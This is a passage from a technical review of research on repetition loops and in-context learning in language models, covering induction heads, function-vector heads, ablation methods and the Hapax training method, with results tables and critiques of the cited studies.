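The trace, tr, adds up each word's probability of leading back to itself after 2k steps, or two trips around a loop of k words. Dividing by (ζn)ᵏ makes R smaller when each word has many possible successors. Greedy decoding leaves each word with one successor, so ζn is 1 and R can grow without limit.

From this, Fu and colleagues derived an upper limit on R that rises with a word's *inflow*, the sum, over all other words, of the probability that the word comes next. When many words lead to the same word, a text easily returns to it and can then repeat the same sequence. They concluded that loops come from properties of language itself. They merged common pairs that end in a high-inflow word into single tokens, which reduced repetition in translation and in ordinary text generation.

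This explains how a text can return to an earlier word, but not why loops become harder to leave. A model that uses only the previous word is as likely to repeat the loop after ten cycles as after one, whereas Xu and colleagues found that the probability rises with each copy. Fu and colleagues extended their own result to models that use more context by treating the extra context as small random deviations that average out to zero. Copying from the context is a systematic deviation, so the extension doesn't cover the behaviour that induction heads produce.

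Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested how repetition in training text affects a model's output. They sorted each of five collections by how often word pairs recur within a text, split it into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and the rate of repetition in their output was more than ten times the rate in the training text. But highly repetitive texts may also differ in subject or format, so sorting alone does not isolate the effect of repetition.

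In their second experiment, they kept the training text the same but randomly blocked attention to words in repeated phrases during training, a method they call *repetition dropout*. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of random words. The table gives the results for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

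| | Repeated word pairs in the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Attention to random words blocked | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Attention to repeated words blocked | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | |

The large difference between the two kinds of blocking is strong evidence that learning from repeated words causes much of the looping. The higher perplexity also shows why a model learns to use repeated words. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrences of a word from an ordinary GPT-2, words tied to the subject of the text became noticeably less probable, while the probabilities of grammatical words and set phrases hardly changed. Access to earlier words helps a model predict that an article about generals will mention generals again.

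Li and colleagues also tested whether reducing inflow explains why the remedy proposed by Fu and colleagues works. The full method merged pairs that made up 31.1% of the training words and lowered the repetition rate from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that were also repeated within a sentence affected 8.1% of the words and lowered the rate to 43.6%. Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs raised the rate to 52.4%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing repetition in the training text.

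### Loops in reasoning models

Loops have become a practical problem again with models that write out long chains of reasoning. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition maths problems to several open models and counted an answer as looping if the same 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned from. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so they looked for a cause in what the student had failed to learn.

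They reproduced the problem in a small transformer trained to find its way through a graph. At one junction, the training examples took the correct path 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. The model could not learn which of five paths was correct, so it would be expected to split the 70% evenly among them, at 14% each. Going back to the start, at 30%, then becomes the most probable choice, and greedy decoding repeatedly chooses it, starting a loop without any copying.

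In another version, all five paths were equally likely in the training examples. The trained model gave some of them slightly higher probability, and its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. It might have been copying its earlier move, but copying cannot easily explain why its second choice was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, since greedy decoding outputs only the first choice.

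Copying-like behaviour appeared once a loop was under way, but only when the training data included examples of looping. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in 1,000 with a path that only looped. The model's probability of returning to the start then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant. The self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured may therefore need very little repetitive training text. The main experiments do not show which components learned this behaviour, since none removed attention heads.

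Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, report that before larger reasoning models began to repeat sentences word for word, their internal representations were already cycling through the same few groups as the models made the same attempts in different words. Attention to the repeated text then rose as the loop continued. Literal induction needs matching tokens, so it probably did not start these loops, although it could have helped to keep them going. Duan and colleagues only observed the attention, and it may have risen partly because there was more repeated text to attend to.

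### Comparing finished models

If training text determined whether a model loops, models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models by giving each one pairs of random tokens. A program adds the model's most probable next token to the pair, drops the oldest token and repeats. From each of 96 starting pairs, the sequence may settle on a single token that follows itself forever, called a fixed point.

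Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are transformers of similar size, both trained on the Pile, but Pythia-160M settled in this way from 43% of the starting pairs and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%. Across model sizes, the rate was between 37% and 80% for Pythia and never above 5% for GPT-Neo. Most of the models in both families tended toward the same token, a line break, but the Pythia models stayed on it while the GPT-Neo models moved on. The training collection and the number of parameters therefore do not by themselves determine the outcome of this test. The two families also differ in other ways, such as the order of the training text and the training schedule, and the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

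The test also differs greatly from ordinary looping, because a model that sees only two tokens cannot accumulate copies of a sentence. Vera Zúñiga reports that the fixed points disappeared in four of six models when the window grew to 16 tokens. Zúñiga also points out that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training. The results of Li and colleagues still hold, because training text can strongly affect looping even if other factors do too.

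Pythia-410M settled on a fixed point from 46% of starting pairs, and a version trained on the Pile with duplicate documents removed did so from 43%. This comparison is an imperfect test of the training text's effect. The second model went through its smaller collection about one and a half times, which put some of the duplication back. Removing duplicate documents also leaves the repetition *within* each document, which is what Li and colleagues studied.

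### Whether data and circuits are rival causes

Repeating a phrase within a document and repeating a whole document during training can have opposite effects on copying. A model predicts a repeated phrase better if it looks back at the earlier text, but it can memorise a repeated document instead. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that a small share of duplicated text did more harm to copying than to anything else they compared. When 3% of the training tokens came from repeated data, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied a paragraph only as well as models a third of their size, while their general performance fell by the equivalent of at most 15% of their parameters. Their induction heads also had lower prefix-matching scores.

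Repetition within documents is the kind that should produce induction heads. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Aoyama and Wilcox describe it with two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and *reliability* is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. If four tokens in a sequence of ten are repeats, and two of those four are followed by the same token as before, the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5. According to Vera Zúñiga's summary of their results, the frequency of repeated word pairs governs whether induction heads form.

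On this evidence, training data and circuits are mostly compatible explanations for repetition loops. Repetition in the training text rewards a model for attending to earlier text, training builds components that do this, and those components can later sustain a loop. Repetition dropout fits this account particularly well because it keeps every word of the training text and only stops the model from attending to the repeated ones. It could equally count as evidence for the circuit explanation.

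No one has yet measured both repetition in the training text and copying components in the same models. Li and colleagues showed that blocking attention to repeated words reduces loops, but not whether it does so by weakening induction heads or reducing the number of repetition neurons. A link between repeated text and copying components would explain only part of the looping, since the graph model of Pipis and colleagues looped simply because it had not learned which way to go.

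## What models lose when induction heads are removed

In the experiments on wrong labels and distractors, researchers removed heads because the prompts were misleading the model. But most prompts are helpful, and a model that copies less may also learn less from them. Two often-cited studies measured this effect and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. One described induction heads as essential to in-context learning, while the other found that removing them from larger models did little more harm than removing random heads. The studies chose the heads differently and tested the models on different kinds of tasks.

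### Labels that the model has to look up

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score on random tokens repeated four times. Only about 3% of Llama's heads scored 0.3 or more, though some scored as high as 0.98. They then removed the top 1% or 3% of heads (about 10 or 31 in Llama) by replacing each head's output with its average over 500 long stretches of ordinary English. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

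The first tasks used meaningless labels. In one, as in the tasks Doan and colleagues used, the model had to label repeating strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and other strings as "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". If the question was "mango shark", the examples never included "mango monkey", so the model had to match categories as well as words. A harder version used four labels.

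| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama, word pairs, 4 labels, 20 examples | 78.3% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
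| InternLM2, word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| InternLM2, word pairs, 4 labels, 20 examples | 77.3% | 67.9% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 32%, is in percentage points and comes from removing only 1% of the heads. Removing 3% lowered Llama's accuracy on repeated letters by almost 40 points, to near chance. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by nearly 12 points, so about 28 points of the loss are specific to the high-scoring heads. InternLM2 lost much less accuracy on the two-label word pairs, perhaps because its remaining heads could do the same job.

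### Labels that already mean something

Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary classification tasks. They defined the *ICL benefit* as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. The table shows this benefit for Llama-3-8B in percentage points, calculated from their full results.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
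| Opinion or fact (SUBJ) | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| Word senses (WIC) | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Inference (RTE) | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 | −5.8 | 5.1 |
| Average | 9.1 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

Removing induction heads from Llama eliminated about half of the average benefit of examples. The paper's abstract describes few-shot performance as falling close to the zero-shot level, which is true of some tasks but too strong for Llama as a whole. The paper's percentages also make some small changes look large. The 113% decline in benefit it reports for film reviews is only 2.5 points, because the examples had added just 2.2 points. The benefit can also rise while accuracy falls. Removing random heads seemed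 to make examples more useful for questions about a passage, because it lowered accuracy by 5.9 points without examples and by only 2.5 points with them.

Changing the labels had a much larger effect. Removing the top 1% of heads lowered Llama's ten-shot accuracy on film reviews by 2.1 points when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but by 23.3 points, from 94.0% to 70.7%, when they were "Foo" and "Bar". Removing random heads with the "Foo" and "Bar" labels lowered accuracy by one point. On hate speech and on opinions, accuracy with the meaningless labels fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Llama evidently needs these heads to learn what a label stands for, but needs them much less when the label's ordinary meaning already gives the answer. InternLM2 is a partial exception, as it lost less than two points on film reviews even with meaningless labels, but up to 20 points on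 other tasks.

### Blocking attention to the labels

A high score on random tokens does not prove that a head matches and copies during these tasks. Crosbie and Shutova therefore also tried *attention knockout* on the artificial tasks. They left the heads in place but prevented each token from using them to attend to any token that had followed an earlier token of the same category. At the final colon, for example, the heads could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons.

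In Llama, blocking this attention pattern in the top 3% of heads did less damage than removing the heads completely. Accuracy fell to 58.7% rather than 51.5% on repeated letters, and to 82.2% rather than 69.4% on the two-label word pairs. In InternLM2, blocking did more damage than removal on repeated letters, leaving accuracy at 61.2% instead of 72.5%. A head that cannot attend to the labels has to attend to something else, and the resulting output may reduce accuracy more than the head's average output does.

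The knockout is good evidence that the heads need to read the labels, but it doesn't show how they use the labels. A head could copy the label of the most similar example or combine many examples into a description of the task, and the knockout would disrupt it in either case.

### Heads that carry a description of the task

In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers found that the outputs of certain attention heads contain a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. They called it a *function vector* or *task vector*. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model do the task without any examples. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), adding a function vector to Gemma-2-2B raised its accuracy from 1% to 86% on a rule in which the third item repeats the first. A random vector of the same size left accuracy at 0.5%.

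In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that produce function vectors with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified the function-vector heads using a procedure Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024.

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task, such as pairing words with their opposites, and average the head's output over them. The average blurs the individual words and keeps what the prompts have in common.
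2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" may be followed by "small". The examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with the average from step 1, and measure how much the right answer gains.

If f(y) is the model's output for the right answer y, the function-vector score of a head is

S = f(y | shuffled prompt, with the head's average inserted) − f(y | shuffled prompt).

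A head with a high score offsets some of the damage from shuffling, even though the prompt no longer shows the task. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 26 tasks, then removed heads and measured the effect on 19 other tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

### Separating two overlapping groups

Yin and Steinhardt classed the top 2% of heads by function-vector score as function-vector heads and the top 2% by induction score as induction heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. The scores were still related. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

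Removing heads by induction score alone can give misleading results, because some of those heads may also be function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt did this, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. As they removed more heads, up to 20% of the total, the drop approached that from removing function-vector heads, but by then the two sets had many heads in common. They therefore repeated the test, removing the heads with the highest induction scores except any in the top 2% for function vectors, and separately the heads with the highest function-vector scores except any in the top 2% for induction.

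With this exclusion, removing induction heads from models of more than a billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two groups grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either group did about the same harm. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, may have attributed to induction heads the effects of the few that also carry function vectors.

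The comparison slightly favours function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt selected function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers, and induction heads by where they attend in a string of random tokens. Heads chosen for their effect on answers are likely to matter more in a test of answers, even on new tasks. Excluding dual-purpose heads from the induction group also can't show which of their properties matters, because their matching and copying may be part of what made them useful.

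Yin and Steinhardt also measured the benefit of context as Olsson and colleagues had, by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text. On this measure the order reversed in models above 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank with size. A head that finds and repeats names is useful late in a document, but it has little to repeat in a list of opposites. Olsson and colleagues' case for induction heads and the case for function-vector heads can therefore both be right, each on its own measure.

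A group of heads can also seem unimportant when its members have large but opposite effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, selected candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models that had to infer rules such as "answer A if two numbers add up to more than 7". Some heads, called writers, supported the right label, while others, called cancellers, suppressed it. For one family of rules in Pythia-410M, removing the writers lowered the right label's lead by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both barely changed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points across the six combinations of model and rule family. The models were not very good at these tasks, and the largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%.

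The same thing could happen with induction heads if the removed group includes suppressing heads such as L10H7 in GPT-2. Removing useful copying heads and suppressing heads together may do no more harm than removing random heads, because their effects offset each other. Yin and Steinhardt's main comparison does not rule this out.

### From induction to function vectors during training

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through training using eight snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the other direction.

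Yin and Steinhardt proposed two explanations. They favoured the first, in which heads learn induction, a simple form of matching, and this helps some of them develop a more general mechanism that works better. In the second, function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because they now attend to more kinds of text. Yin and Steinhardt thought this fitted less well with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that had low induction scores. However, the first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

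Few-shot accuracy began to rise during training when induction heads appeared, long before strong function-vector heads did, which suggests that induction contributed early. But this order doesn't show that function vectors depend on induction, because a model might learn them without forming induction heads first. To find out, researchers would have to interfere with induction during training, since removing heads from a finished model doesn't change how it learned.

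### Copying tokens and copying meanings

To translate a word, a model has to find it in the prompt, but copying its tokens would give the wrong language. Feucht, Todd and colleagues proposed in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) that models have a second set of induction heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. They call these *concept induction heads* and the ordinary ones *token induction heads*.

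Their test uses the fact that many words take up several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, may become "w", "ax" and "wing". They wrote a string of random tokens followed by such a word, and then repeated the string up to the word's first token. In a second, corrupted prompt, they replaced everything before the repetition with other tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the first prompt, at the position just before the word, and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt. They then measured the change in the probability of the word's second token:

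concept-copying score = average of [P(second token | head's output inserted) − P(second token | corrupted prompt)].

The insertion happens two positions before that token, so a head that passes on only the next token should not help much. A gain suggests that the head carried the whole word. To score token copying, Feucht and colleagues replaced the word with random tokens and measured the very next one. The two scores were unrelated or negatively related in all four models they tested. Token heads tended to attend to the token that came next, and concept heads to the last token of the next word, where models usually store a word's meaning.

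They then gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate, or turn into synonyms or opposites, and replaced each top head's output with its average over ordinary documents. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
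| Translation, synonyms, opposites | unaffected | large loss |

This crossed pattern is strong evidence for two routes, because general damage to the model would not produce it. The model could still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them by either route. The test is also fairer to token copying than Yin and Steinhardt's comparison, since Feucht and colleagues selected both groups of heads by their effect on the output.

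With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as more compact code that does the same thing, but the compact code from Llama-2-7B did not match the original's behavior. These are single examples, but they show that losing exact copying can introduce errors in programming.

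The division was less clear in other models. Removing concept heads also made OLMo-2-7B worse at copying nonsense, and removing token heads also made Pythia-6.9B worse at translation, synonyms and opposites. Feucht and colleagues noted that Pythia had trained on far less text than the others and suggested that it might not have fully separated the two routes. This matters for Yin and Steinhardt's results, because seven of their 12 models were Pythia models. They found that removing induction heads from Pythia-6.9B did little harm when they spared function-vector heads, but Feucht and colleagues did not spare those heads. Overlap between the two kinds of head could therefore explain why the studies' results differ.

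Concept heads and function-vector heads also overlap to some extent. In both Llama models, the same head ranked first on both scores. But the two groups seem to do different things. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7B tended to output the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. When they inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the German prompt's word but gave it in English. The language did not always change, though, and stayed Chinese when the function-vector outputs came from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt. Translation needs both the word and the target language, and removing either group of heads damaged it.

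### When the right label is missing from the prompt

A model sometimes gives a correct label that appears in none of its examples, which copying cannot explain. To account for this, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* that examples help by removing information that doesn't matter for the task. Without examples, they argued, a model's representation of an input supports many different answers. After "Donald Trump, label:", the model may favour "President" although the user wants "Male".

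To find the relevant information, they trained a filter that kept only a few directions of the residual stream, using inputs without examples, paired with their correct labels. They then measured how much of the variation between inputs lay in those directions when the model did have examples. They called a head a *denoising head* if removing it lowered this share by more than 5%. Denoising heads were rarely the ones that attend most to labels, and the one they examined most closely attended almost entirely to the current input.

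The accuracies below are averages over six classification datasets, with eight examples in the prompt. An answer counted as correct only if the model ranked it above everything else in its vocabulary, so accuracy without examples was close to zero.

| Model | Right label shown: intact | Denoising heads off | Random heads off | Right label absent: intact | Denoising heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
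| Llama-3.2-1B | 73.4% | 56.5% | 69.0% | 14.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 21.7% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.4% | 70.3% | 76.4% | 23.5% | 11.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 78.9% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 48.7% | 37.5% | 46.3% |

When Cho and colleagues removed denoising heads, accuracy with absent labels dropped almost to zero in the smallest model. The other models kept between a third and three quarters of their accuracy, possibly because the search covered only some of their layers. These results support the conclusion that some heads help a model use examples without copying their labels. They don't support the broader conclusion that Cho and colleagues drew from the near-zero accuracy, that induction and denoising heads together account for nearly all in-context learning.

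In a two-class task, if the prompt leaves out the right label, as in Liu's prompts, every example has the same wrong label, so induction heads can only promote a wrong answer. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* reports that accuracy rose as the researchers suppressed induction heads on prompts without the right label. Removing induction heads can therefore help or hurt accuracy, depending on the examples in the prompt.

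The denoising account also has a limit. Classification maps many inputs onto a few labels, so a model can discard some information and still pick the right label. Naming a country's capital is different because each country has its own answer. Cho and colleagues found no filter that improved on the original model for capitals, although they found one that did for people's professions.

### Zero or mean ablation

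These studies also differ in how they removed heads. Cho and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, while Crosbie and Shutova, Yin and Steinhardt, and Feucht and colleagues replaced them with averages in their main experiments. An independent researcher's small project from 2026 shows how much this choice can matter. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds when a recent word or phrase repeats. To find the head that drives it, the researcher removed that layer's heads one at a time and measured the feature's activity on 2,000 sequences of the form A B … A.

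| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation of head 3 produced a fall of 57%, which suggests that this head is the main cause. Mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, does not support this. Heads never output exactly zero in training, so the fall may be a reaction to an abnormal input. But mean ablation could also miss a real effect. The averages came from sequences that all contained a repeated token, so they may preserve part of the signal that marks repetition. Averages from text without repetition would make a better comparison. For another feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, removing head 6 caused a fall of about 30% with both methods.

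This case concerns one feature in one layer, and the methods agreed much better on accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova repeated their experiments with zero ablation. When they removed the top 1% of heads, Llama's accuracy on repeated letters was 59.5% with zero ablation and 59.7% with mean ablation. The largest difference was on two-label word pairs with 3% of heads removed, where accuracy was about 10 points higher with zero ablation. Yin and Steinhardt also report that their findings held with zero ablation, so the choice of ablation method probably does not explain why the two studies disagree.

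With mean ablation, the choice of texts to average over matters especially for function-vector heads. Such a head's average output over prompts for a single task carries that task, so inserting it would leave the head's main contribution intact. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by averaging over a mixture of tasks. Wang replaced outputs with averages from prompts for one family of rules. Replacing the writers' outputs this way raised accuracy on one family, although it lowered the correct label's average lead.

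### Matching the heads to the task

The type of task explains more of the disagreement. The answer to an *extractive* task is somewhere in the prompt, while the model must supply the answer to an *abstractive* task itself. A model can learn that repeated letters are labelled "Foo" only from the examples, which also contain the word it has to output. Crosbie and Shutova found the largest losses on this kind of task. When the task is to give the opposite of "hot", the examples only have to show the model which of its existing skills to use. Researchers discovered function vectors using tasks that included opposites, and Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from the same collection.

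Other experiments fit this division. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models predicting artificial token sequences, a task where ordinary knowledge doesn't help. Setting all the induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model, while removing random heads had little effect. When Zheng and Shi removed their 80 shared entrainment heads, performance fell most on made-up labels.

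Many tasks need both function vector heads and induction heads. When Gemma-2-2B has to repeat the first item, for example, the function vector specifies the rule, but the answer is still a token in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that turning off nine heads that retrieve such tokens lowered accuracy from 86% to 13%, even with the function vector in place. This suggests that a model can represent a task correctly and still fail because it cannot retrieve the answer.

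Crosbie and Shutova did not spare function-vector heads, so part of the loss on "Foo" and "Bar" may come from heads that serve as both induction and function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt did spare them, but tested only natural-language tasks. Sparing these heads in a test with meaningless labels would show how much of the loss comes from induction alone. Llama-2-7B's failure to copy nonsense tokens suggests that at least some of it does.

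The harm from removing induction heads also depends on how a model was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters with a grown model and a looped model of the same effective depth. The grown model started small and gained layers during training by duplicating existing ones, while the looped model applied a shared block of layers twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Removing induction heads harmed the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, both in few-shot tasks and in predicting late tokens. Most of the strong induction heads in the grown model descended from heads that had formed early and been copied into later layers.

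## A model trained with little reward for copying

Ablating a head in a trained model tests whether the model needs that head now, not whether it needed the head to learn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for induction heads in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms.

Ablating heads in a finished model can understate or overstate their importance to learning an ability. Some heads matter early in training and later stop mattering. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports such a group in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Zeroing these heads when they had formed lowered accuracy on an artificial induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but zeroing them at the end of training made almost no difference. Ablating only the finished model would not have revealed their earlier role. A finished model may also depend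 on a head only because that head happened to form, when a model trained without it would have learned the same ability in another way.

Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads develop from them. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (first posted in November 2025 as *In-Context Learning Without Copying*). They trained models with almost no reward for copying, then tested whether the models could still learn abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital, from examples.

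### Attempts to block the heads directly

Sahin and colleagues first tried to prevent induction heads from forming by adding a penalty for prefix matching to the training objective, but this failed. When they calculated the penalty on random sequences, the model avoided the attention pattern on those sequences but still copied in ordinary text. When they calculated it on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still repeat random tokens because it read the same information from a neighbouring position.

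The researchers also tried resetting every head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. The model kept learning to copy as long as copying improved its predictions. This is also a reason not to rely on prefix-matching scores alone, since a model with low scores may still copy.

### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

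Their final method, called Hapax, changes what the model gains from copying. A *hapax legomenon* is a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads the whole text, but training ignores its prediction of any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If xⱼ is the token at position j, training ignores position j when there is an earlier position i with

xᵢ₋₁ = xⱼ₋₁ and xᵢ = xⱼ.

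The loss is the average over the remaining positions, U:

loss = −(1/|U|) × Σ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens), summed over the positions t in U.

If each word is one token, four tokens in the sentence "the old mill burned and the old mill became a new mill" repeat an earlier token.

| Repeated token | Pair it completes | Seen before? | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the (6th word) | and the | no | yes |
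| old (7th) | the old | yes | no |
| mill (8th) | old mill | yes | no |
| mill (12th) | new mill | no | yes |

An induction head could have predicted the second "old" and the second "mill", so training ignores both. It could not have predicted the second "the" or the last "mill", because different words come before them.

The rule removes the reward for copying and also discourages the model from predicting what an induction head would promote. After the second "mill", an induction head would promote "burned", which followed the first one, but the next word is "became", and this position counts toward the loss. Whenever the current token has occurred before and the next position counts, every token that followed it earlier is wrong, because the rule excludes positions where the correct token completes a repeated pair.

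Sahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. The Hapax rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. They also trained a stricter version that treated similar tokens as matches, because "National" with a space in front is a different token from "National" without one. Two tokens matched if the cosine similarity of their starting vectors was above 0.3, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This version excluded 52.5% of the tokens.

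### How much copying the training removed

To measure copying, the researchers gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. Compared with the ordinary model, accuracy was 66% lower in the Hapax model and 89% lower in the stricter version. These are relative drops, so the Hapax model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy.

The Hapax model also did worse on 23 of the 24 extractive tasks, whose answers appear in the prompt, that showed a significant difference. When the task was to give the first of five words, the ordinary model was right 95.6% of the time and the Hapax model 17.1%, slightly below the 20% expected from picking one of the five at random. The Hapax model correctly found a person's name in a sentence 19.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the ordinary model. Even if such a model improved on other tasks, it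 would be of little use for answering questions from documents.

### Tasks that need a new answer

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks with five demonstrations each. The Hapax model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was significant. Its average accuracy over all 34 was slightly lower, at 19.5% compared with 20.6%, because it did much worse on a few classification tasks. Its performance on copying, by contrast, fell sharply.

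Some of these tasks are not entirely abstractive. A review's label is not in the review, but the correct label, "positive" or "negative", very probably appears in the demonstrations. With five demonstrations, each equally likely to have either label, it appears at least once in 97% of prompts. A model can therefore score well by repeating a label from the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers reran the tasks with demonstrations that never had the same answer as the test question.

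| Task | Ordinary model | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax model | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 64.6% | 2.7% | 17.4% | 36.8% |
| Topic of a news story | 32.7% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Instrument a person plays | 23.9% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Capital of a country | 29.6% | 30.7% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Past tense of a verb | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
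| Average of all 34 tasks | 20.6% | 15.1% | 19.5% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model's accuracy at naming the instrument each person plays fell to zero when the demonstrations showed only other instruments. If it had known the instruments, it should still have named some correctly. The task has only four possible answers, so when the demonstrations could include the correct one, copying from the prompt would often have been right by luck. For capitals, where nearly every question has its own answer, excluding the correct answer from the demonstrations made almost no difference. This contrast is good evidence that much of the ordinary model's accuracy on tasks with few labels came from copying.

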